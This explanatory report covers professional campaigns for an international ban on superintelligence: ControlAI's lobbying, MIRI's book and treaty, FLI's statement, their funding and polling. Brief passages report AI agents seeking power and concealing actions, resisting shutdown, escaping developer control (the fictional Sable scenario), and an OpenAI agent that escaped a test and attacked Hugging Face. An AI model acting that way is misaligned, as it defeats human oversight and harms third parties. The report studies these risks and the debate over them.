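# Professional advocacy for an international ban on superintelligence

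## Who is asking for a ban on superintelligence, and what do they mean by it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though many leading AI companies say they intend to within a decade. Since 2024, a few organisations have been pressing governments to ban it through national law and treaty. The most prominent are ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research body in California; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They brief legislators, draft bills and treaties, publish, and collect signatures from well-known people, but mostly leave street protest to others.

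Advocates of a ban define superintelligence in different ways. The preamble to FLI's October 2025 statement, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, defines it by ability, as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, goes further in a September 2026 opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and defines it as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control".

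The difference matters because few people would defend building something uncontrollable, so a definition that includes loss of control settles most of the argument in advance. A system that outperformed every human but still obeyed its operators would meet FLI's definition but not Miotti's, so a ban based on FLI's wording also needs an argument that such ability is dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty instead limits the computation used in training. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, it would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took more than ten times that. The draft would therefore stop the training of many systems that nobody calls superintelligent, as a safety margin against building one that is.

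The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone starts from how companies make AI today. Developers train a system, partly by rewarding results they like, rather than writing goals into it, and they have no reliable way to check what goals it ends up with. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of some kind, and that an agent with almost any goal does better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, said in a statement reported in Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* that training for reward could push AI agents to seek power and conceal what they are doing. He added that once AI systems automate AI research, each generation could speed up the next, which leaves people less time to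 notice a fault. A system that outmatched humanity and had different goals could kill people without malice, by putting their land or energy to other uses, and they could not take back control afterwards. The weakest step in the argument is the move from "we cannot verify its goals" to "its goals will be lethal". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, but this is a judgement, not a calculation. Christiano says that without more robust alignment (methods for making an AI's aims match human intentions) he expects permanent loss of control, and that most people "could" then die.

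### What they want, and how they go about it

People who take this argument seriously ask for different things. A permanent ban forbids superintelligence and has no provision for being lifted. A conditional ban forbids it until stated conditions are met. A pause temporarily halts work on AI above some level, whether or not the systems are superintelligent. Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it. Safety rules, such as testing, reporting and audits, let development continue under supervision.

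A group can pursue any of the five aims through insider methods or protest. Insider methods are private briefings, legislative drafting, expert reports and elite endorsements. Protest can extend to civil disobedience.

ControlAI comes closest to seeking a permanent ban by insider methods. It wants an international prohibition with no condition for ending it, and works mainly through meetings with lawmakers. FLI's October 2025 statement, a short text with many signatures, asks for a conditional ban, to last until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. FLI had used the same method in March 2023, when its open letter sought a six-month pause in AI training. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored that call. "Pacing" is the companies' own word for what the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in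 September 2026. Miotti answered that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a good example of insider work on safety rules. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it grew to 28 staff that year, and its director advised the European AI Office on the office's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Protesters have made similar demands to all of these, though some match only loosely. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who helped found the group Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. His chalkboard read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). This slogan included no condition for resuming development, and its target was broader than superintelligence. Irreplaceable, a group that launched in August 2026, set out to organise walkouts at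 more than 100 American colleges. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the group wants AI paused and placed under public control, which is closer to a conditional ban than to a simple time-out.

PauseAI is the clearest example of a group calling for a pause. It is a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, and it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in September 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. It does not allow civil resistance or direct action, so Reichstadter and others went elsewhere. The nearest thing to a protest for pacing is Robert O'Callahan's public resignation from Google, where he worked on faster chips for AI. He resigned because he thinks AI is already progressing too fast, and the newsletter thezvi reprinted his notice in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. HIC, a grassroots group whose executive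 director helped organise the People's Climate March, builds public pressure for "AI safeguards".

Organisations that work quietly with officials can still have ambitious aims. ControlAI and LawAI both work this way, but ControlAI wants to end research towards superintelligence, while LawAI would leave it to regulators. An organisation's aims can also change. FLI asked for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in February 2026 FLI paid for an $8 million American advertising campaign that closed with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI".

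ControlAI's wording varies with the audience too. More than 125 lawmakers back its British campaign statement, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The statement calls superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security and asks the government for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not use the word "prohibition". In the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), ControlAI describes its purpose as safety standards and oversight mechanisms for advanced AI, and does not mention a ban. This wording is consistent with seeking a ban, which is a form of binding regulation. But a lawmaker could back the British statement without supporting a ban, so the number of backers is weaker evidence of support for one than it appears. A similar caution applies to FLI's list. Stuart Russell, the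 Berkeley computer scientist, signed the call for a prohibition but wrote alongside it that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

### The organisations and their money

ControlAI says it was founded in October 2023. Miotti had been head of strategy and governance at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and two of Conjecture's founders followed him. Gabriel Alfour helped set up ControlAI, and Connor Leahy runs its American arm. The group first ran several campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024, it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and, in the United States, a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

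MIRI is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and for most of its history it did technical research. It began addressing the general public only recently, and its best-known product is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. FLI was founded in 2014 and has long campaigned through open letters.

| Organisation | Founded | Leading figures | Staff and money, with dates |
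|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | October 2023 | Andrea Miotti (chief executive), Connor Leahy (US director) | Fewer than 15 staff (2025); seeks about $50 million a year (2026); Jaan Tallinn a funder (press reports, September 2026) |
| MIRI | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky (founder), Nate Soares, Malo Bourgon | About $1.45 million in gifts from Tallinn (running total since 2012, as reported in 2026) |
| FLI | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre (executive director) | $8 million for one US advertising campaign (February 2026); Tallinn a co-founder |

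The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, and ControlAI's $50 million is the yearly budget it would like to have. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call this a very rough estimate that could be anything from $30 million to $80 million. They give themselves about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million and about 30% with $500 million, and say both probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. For comparison, Anthropic alone gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safety rules and funds election committees, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

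Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, appears more than once in the table. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he has given about $170 million to AI safety causes, according to his own published list. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic has since priced its stock market debut at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. The size of his stake is not public, but NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* relays estimates that he could gain tens of billions of dollars.

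*The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, quotes the *Guardian* and *Wired* on Tallinn's support for ControlAI. Its author has since withdrawn the claim in the title. The article also argues that the bills ControlAI helped to write would spare closed systems like Anthropic's and burden developers who release their models openly. The financial ties seem well documented, but the inference from them is much weaker. Neither newspaper gave an amount, and a ban that worked would stop Anthropic as well as its rivals from building the superintelligence they say they are working towards. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn says he invested to steer the companies towards safety, and that this "Plan A failed".

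A milder version of the complaint is valid. Organisations that share a patron or a founder are less independent of one another than their separate names suggest, so their agreement counts for less. Official records add little about who funds them. In the Bundestag register, ControlAI's American arm reports donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025 and lists a single large donor, Secure Future Research. According to sayerji, that is the registered name of ControlAI's own British company.

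### What "professionalized" means in practice

At ControlAI, professional advocacy means paid staff, legal drafting and a record of every meeting. Its employees are few and often junior. In Canada, one person with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues write that proposals for bills and treaties take a team of policy researchers and the help of parliamentary lawyers, and they do not expect any government to adopt a draft unchanged. A draft gives legislators something to criticise and shows that a ban can take legal form. MIRI's draft treaty serves a similar purpose on a larger scale, with fifteen articles and arms control precedents for each.

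Miotti and colleagues liken the meetings to a sales funnel. Staff brief a lawmaker and end by asking for public support of the campaign statement. They also count a harder result, a public declaration that mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, but only if ControlAI briefed the speaker beforehand. ControlAI uses such numbers because a new graduate can take one and "make it go up". The post contrasts this with "artisanal" work, which depends on exceptional people and is hard to repeat. Its main example of artisanal work is MIRI's book, because "you can't publish a book every week".

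A target for signatures favours a text that is easy to sign, a drawback the post does not discuss at length. A request for binding regulation is easier to sign than a call for a ban. The second count partly corrects for this, because giving a speech about extinction is a more deliberate act than signing a text. Pay does not distinguish insiders from protesters. Irreplaceable offers its campus organisers $2,000 a week, and Pull The Plug, a British direct-action group of about 300 members, has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

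### Timeline

- March 2023: FLI's open letter asks for a six-month halt to AI training.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction from AI; heads of leading AI companies sign it.
- October 2023: Miotti founds ControlAI.
- November 2024: ControlAI begins briefing lawmakers on superintelligence.
- Mid-2025: ControlAI starts briefings in the US Congress.
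- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book; Reichstadter begins his hunger strike.
- 22 October 2025: FLI releases the Statement on Superintelligence.
- November 2025: MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes its draft treaty.
- February 2026: FLI's advertising campaign starts in the United States.
- By March 2026: A British supporter of ControlAI (2026) submits an amendment on superintelligent AI to a cybersecurity bill.
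- 15 June 2026: Lord Browne, a former UK defence secretary who advises ControlAI, argues for a ban in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that an AI agent escaped a test and attacked the company Hugging Face; the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act enters the US Congress.
- 3 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a US bill to ban superintelligence.
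- 8 September 2026: Alex Sobel MP introduces the British bill, which ControlAI wrote.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that draws more than 125 million views; company heads call for pacing.
- October 2026: Hundreds of protesters rally outside the London headquarters of the software company Palantir.
- November 2026: Anthropic goes public.

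## Why did MIRI turn to public persuasion, and what did its 2025 book achieve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes what followed in MIRI's 2024 strategy update. From 2013 the institute worked mostly on the theory of how an artificial agent should reason, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this second effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

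Two things changed MIRI's plans in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Bourgon wrote that humanity knew vastly less about aligning such systems than it would probably need to, and that the field was "very unlikely" to catch up in time to prevent extinction. MIRI still thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

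The other change was in how people outside the field reacted. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the site's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon took such reactions as a sign that governments might act. He still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Anyone who thinks alignment research is going better than MIRI does therefore has less reason to adopt its new strategy.

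MIRI's new priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better, which amounts to a conditional ban. Communications came second, in support of that aim, and research came third. As a fallback, MIRI asked governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development if they later decide they must. One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that MIRI's advantage was research and that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

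The communications plan that followed was deliberately blunt. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window (the range of ideas considered politically respectable), not shift it. Legislators normally trade one demand against another, and MIRI feared that such bargaining would weaken any AI law until it was useless. It thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they truly believed that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Advisers urged more diplomacy. MIRI replied that plenty of other groups were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. The plan included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference covering what the book had to leave out.

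### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) came out on 16 September 2025. It argues in five steps that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

The argument begins with the point that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers choose the data and write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system's outputs score better. The engineers can read all of those numbers but can't tell from them why the system behaves as it does. If it starts threatening users, they have no faulty line of code to correct.

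Next, training does not reliably produce the goals its designers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. The book compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted this. Similarly, an AI rewarded for being helpful might pursue a different goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

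The third step is the conflict over resources and control described earlier, and the fourth is that humans would lose it. The book includes a fictional scenario in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer it as a forecast. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than how it would happen, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

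Finally, humanity may get only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but an AI strong enough to defeat humanity cannot be recalled for repairs. The book compares it to a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot reach after launch. So it hardly matters who builds the AI, since a careful company in a democracy would face the same problem as a reckless one elsewhere.

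They propose a worldwide halt, with governments bringing powerful AI chips into monitored facilities. The book suggests a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone outside that system. Governments would also ban the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient, because such research lets people do more with fewer chips. MIRI put a draft treaty on the book's website to accompany the launch.

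### How MIRI promoted it

MIRI announced the book in May 2025 and spent the next four months asking supporters to preorder it. Preorders generally count towards a book's first-week sales, which decide whether it makes the bestseller lists. MIRI called preorders "exceptionally helpful". People who preordered could attend two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and the popular science blogger Tim Urban, and supporters could enter a competition to design the advertisements.

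Most of the endorsements MIRI sought came from outside the AI industry, including from the security expert Bruce Schneier, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and a retired three-star general. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, who are far apart politically, both praised the book. This range helps keep the issue from becoming partisan, but endorsers don't necessarily agree with the book's argument. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the book raises a serious issue that "demands" attention, which someone who put the risk of extinction at 2% could also say.

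On release day, MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups and said it would consider sending the groups copies of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and went on podcasts including those of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. Some hosts were not allies, including Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment. Bateman introduced the proposed freeze on advanced AI research as "a controversial idea, to say the least", then told listeners that a surprising range of prominent people took it seriously.

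MIRI also met with legislators during the campaign. Bourgon, Soares and MIRI's treaty researchers held most of these meetings, and in late November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who published a video of the meeting. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in total in 2025, similar to earlier years, so the campaign mostly replaced other work. MIRI (2025) reports that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in.

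### How many people it reached, and how many it persuaded

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on its hardcover nonfiction list. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible each named it among the best books of 2025. By June 2026 it was on sale in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions due later in the year. MIRI says the interviews have received millions of views.

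MIRI's newsletters and fundraising posts from December 2025 to June 2026 give no sales figure for the book, and its place on the New York Times bestseller list is a poor substitute for one. A reader in the LessWrong thread *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* wondered what the ranking implied, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. MIRI (2026) wrote in March that without its community's help "we might never have gotten on" the list, so the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it.

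There is some evidence that the book reached legislators. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and mentioned it in February when announcing a bill on keeping AI controllable. According to Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for a talk, speakers have also cited the book in the House of Lords. MIRI also reports that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is the most direct claim of influence on lawmakers but the hardest to check, because MIRI does not name them and politicians are often polite to authors. Sherman's gesture is public, but he may already have been worried about AI before he encountered the book.

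The best measurement of changed minds comes from the audience of a talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He began by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed highly intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. The audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

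Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not move. The paper's abstract leads with a median that went from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic, but respondents chose from seven broad bands and the median only had to cross from one band into the next. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

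| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for newcomers suggests that the argument can persuade people who hear it for the first time and in person. The figure for experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to the objections Kestin raised.

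The study is much weaker evidence about the general public. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at ten times the median that AI researchers gave in a large 2023 survey. They answered the second survey minutes after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was also one of its co-authors. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%. In a July 2023 poll, two years before the book appeared, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement.

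### Objections, and how MIRI answers them

MIRI describes the press reaction as "often polarized", with some journalists calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Critics who share MIRI's worry have also criticized the book. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising post quoted at length from Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to the effective altruism movement. Collier grants that the book is more up to date and accessible than its authors' earlier writing but finds it less coherent, with premises they do not fully explain.

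The premise that there will be only one try needs the most explaining. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will fail first, and people will survive those failures and learn from them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could be an example, since OpenAI discovered what its agents had done and then tightened its controls. MIRI answers that lessons from a system too weak to win may not apply to one that is strong enough. In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI similarly argued that a demonstration cannot really show the abilities it fears most, and that by the time one can, "it will be too late". MIRI may be right, but its reasoning makes the one-try premise very hard to test in advance, because any failure that people survive can be dismissed as not the real test.

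At Harvard, Kestin raised an objection that many machine learning researchers find persuasive. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI could. If so, evolution is a misleading comparison, because natural selection did not involve training on examples of good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that predicting people is different from sharing their aims, just as an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a pub without getting drunk. Their reply shows that imitation does not guarantee shared values, but not that it contributes nothing to them, and the book's certainty depends on something closer to that stronger claim.

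Critics can point to AI researchers' own estimates. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question almost identical to the Harvard one. Their median estimate was 5% and their average 16.2%, far below what "everyone dies" implies. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who build AI for a living may lean towards low estimates, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. In its communications plan, MIRI did not expect to win over most AI experts and did not think it needed to. It may be right about the politics, since a 5% chance of extinction would justify very strong measures in almost any other industry. But a 5% chance supports a weaker argument than the book's, that building superintelligence is an unacceptable gamble. Some readers who would accept that argument will reject the one in the book's title.

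The *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement over tone between MIRI and the incrementalists, who worry about the same danger but prefer partial measures and careful language. Incrementalists believe that moderation preserves their access to government, universities and industry. MIRI believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one. The review notes that both sides say what they honestly think, and that each also believes its own message is better public relations.

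MIRI has admitted to at least one mistake of tone. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and for many readers this overshadowed the rest of the piece. A member of MIRI's staff who helped edit it later said they had not foreseen the reaction and would have worded the passage differently. Two and a half years after the *TIME* article, The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies," researchers warn* still brought up the call for military strikes in its coverage of the book.

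### What MIRI has concluded since

In December 2025, MIRI called the launch a success but thought it "early to confidently assess the book's impact". Staff found their conversations with policymakers more productive than a year before and noticed that coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. MIRI wrote that it "remains to be seen" how much of this would turn into action. It apparently did not yet know which arguments and formats work, since it also wanted to hire someone to measure this.

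MIRI's first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. About 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new, so the book may have attracted some of them. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The communications team had two people at the start of 2024, and later grew from 5 to 13 by March 2026.

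MIRI decided to spend less of 2026 producing new material and more of it helping other people raise the alarm with their own audiences. It urged supporters to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others that includes interviews with two MIRI staff. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which MIRI thought was good for a documentary but short of a critical mass.

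MIRI's largest new project is AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) concedes that StopWatch might surprise long-time readers because it also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that people drawn in by those subjects will keep reading and engage with the argument about extinction. This approach is softer than the 2024 plan, which relied on stating the conclusion as starkly as possible, but the conclusion has not changed. In the same quarter, MIRI published an opinion piece in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, asking the American government to lead a global halt.

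MIRI has also moved closer to street protest. In 2024 it said it would not invest in demonstrations, though some of its staff attended them as individuals. In March 2026, its newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco where Soares planned to speak. MIRI now asks visitors to its website to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 other people make the same pledge.

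## What did the signers of the October 2025 statement agree to?

Five weeks after MIRI's book came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its short *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in force until there is "strong public buy-in" for lifting it and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both reported the launch on 22 October 2025. FLI's press release announcing the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026, five months after the launch.

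The statement's preamble raises concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and, last, extinction. Someone who worries only about jobs could therefore sign in good faith. The signers' comments that Hardin quotes show how much their views differed. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he seems to think possible one day. The actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" to attempt it, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building it immoral. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and serves advertisements, which is largely a complaint about products already on sale. These signers agreed that companies should not build superintelligence now, but differed on whether anyone ever should.

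### What the text leaves open

The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions are met. To judge the scientific condition, someone would have to choose which scientists to ask, and a poll of everyone who publishes on machine learning could produce a different answer from a panel of people who study how AI systems fail. The scientists would also have to predict that the work "will be done" safely, so they would have to trust the company or government doing it as well as its methods.

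FLI appears to treat opinion polls as the test of public buy-in, since its press release says superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in and cites a poll of Americans. But the statement does not specify what percentage of the public must support superintelligence, or whether the public means Americans or everyone the technology would affect.

The statement is not addressed to anyone, and it does not specify which government should act first, how anyone would enforce the prohibition, or at what level of ability or computing power research would become illegal. By contrast, AFP reports that an open letter from AI researchers and industry workers a month earlier asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. FLI also defines superintelligence inconsistently. In the statement's preamble, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release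 the word is "most". A system that beat everyone at science and programming but was bad at judging people might meet only the press release's definition.

One signer's working interpretation, given in the thezvi newsletter post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, is that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. The principle is reasonable, but a regulator applying it would have to estimate that chance for each project, and experts disagree enormously about it.

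On paper the ban is conditional and could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support. A reader who commented on thezvi doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back "more or less forever". FLI's own polling partly backs up this worry. In it, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so public support could not pass 70% unless some of them changed their minds. They might do so if scientists agreed.

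The scientific condition looks harder to meet. As long as nobody can reliably check a trained system's goals, a sceptic can reasonably reject the result of any safety test. Consensus does not require unanimity, but it would be hard to claim while signers as influential as Bengio and Hinton remained opposed. The prohibition could easily last for decades, even if most signers hoped for something shorter.

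### Who signed, and who did not

More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP, and FLI claimed more than 15,000 signatures by that evening. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000. By the end of the month the total was almost 65,000, according to FLI's newsletter, which rounded the number up in its title, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

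Later signature counts conflict. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's site for the statement showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the institute's main website appeared to show 134,015 for the same statement. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the page where people sign. If it is right, the statement gained only about 6,400 signatures in the nine months after October, and Ekō's 5,000 may account for most of those.

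The list is most impressive for its range:

| Group | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao |
| Nobel laureates | Five at launch and eight by the end of October 2025, among them Daron Acemoğlu, Frank Wilczek and John Mather |
| National security | Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama |
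| Politics and media | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Steve Bannon; Glenn Beck; seven former members of Congress |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; Johnnie Moore; Walter Kim |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| AI companies | Emad Mostaque, Peng Zhang, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Arts and celebrity | Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am |

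There seems to be no public record of whom FLI approached and who refused. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Elon Musk signed FLI's pause letter that year. But none of the four appears on FLI's lists of prominent signers of the October 2025 statement, and FLI would surely have advertised their support if they had signed.

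The White House was not sympathetic either. Its science policy director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A week before the launch, White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

### What polls say about a ban

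People choose whether to sign, so even a very long list of signers is weak evidence of what most people think. FLI therefore released a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such AI, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics "extreme risks".

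When asked how development should proceed, 30% said it never should. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control the technology and make it safe. 16% had mixed views, and 16% were happy for companies to develop it in the normal course of business or as fast as possible.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the 30% and the 34%, which is a fair count of the people who would not build it today. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone as an opponent of a race except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible", so it includes the undecided and the about 11% who would let companies carry on as usual.

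Among respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what current AI systems can do, 72% rejected development under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who already worried about AI may have scored higher. Respondents who called themselves advanced or expert users were more open to unrestricted development.

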